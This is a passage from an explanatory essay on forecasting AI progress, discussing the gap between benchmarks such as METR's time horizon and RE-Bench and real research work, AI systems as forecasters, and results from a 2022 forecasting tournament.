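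The most serious objection is that benchmarks differ from real work. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the tasks behind METR's time horizon leave out incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with other people. RE-Bench has seven self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about when AI can replace a research team. Revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone predicted, partly answers this objection because customers pay for more than test scores. But it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can do alone.

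AI systems may soon supply many more forecasts to score. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to unusual questions, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the stock market. Questions about advanced AI differ even more from those on which the systems have done well.

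In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so picking the most accurate short-term forecasters would not show which long-term view to believe. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.
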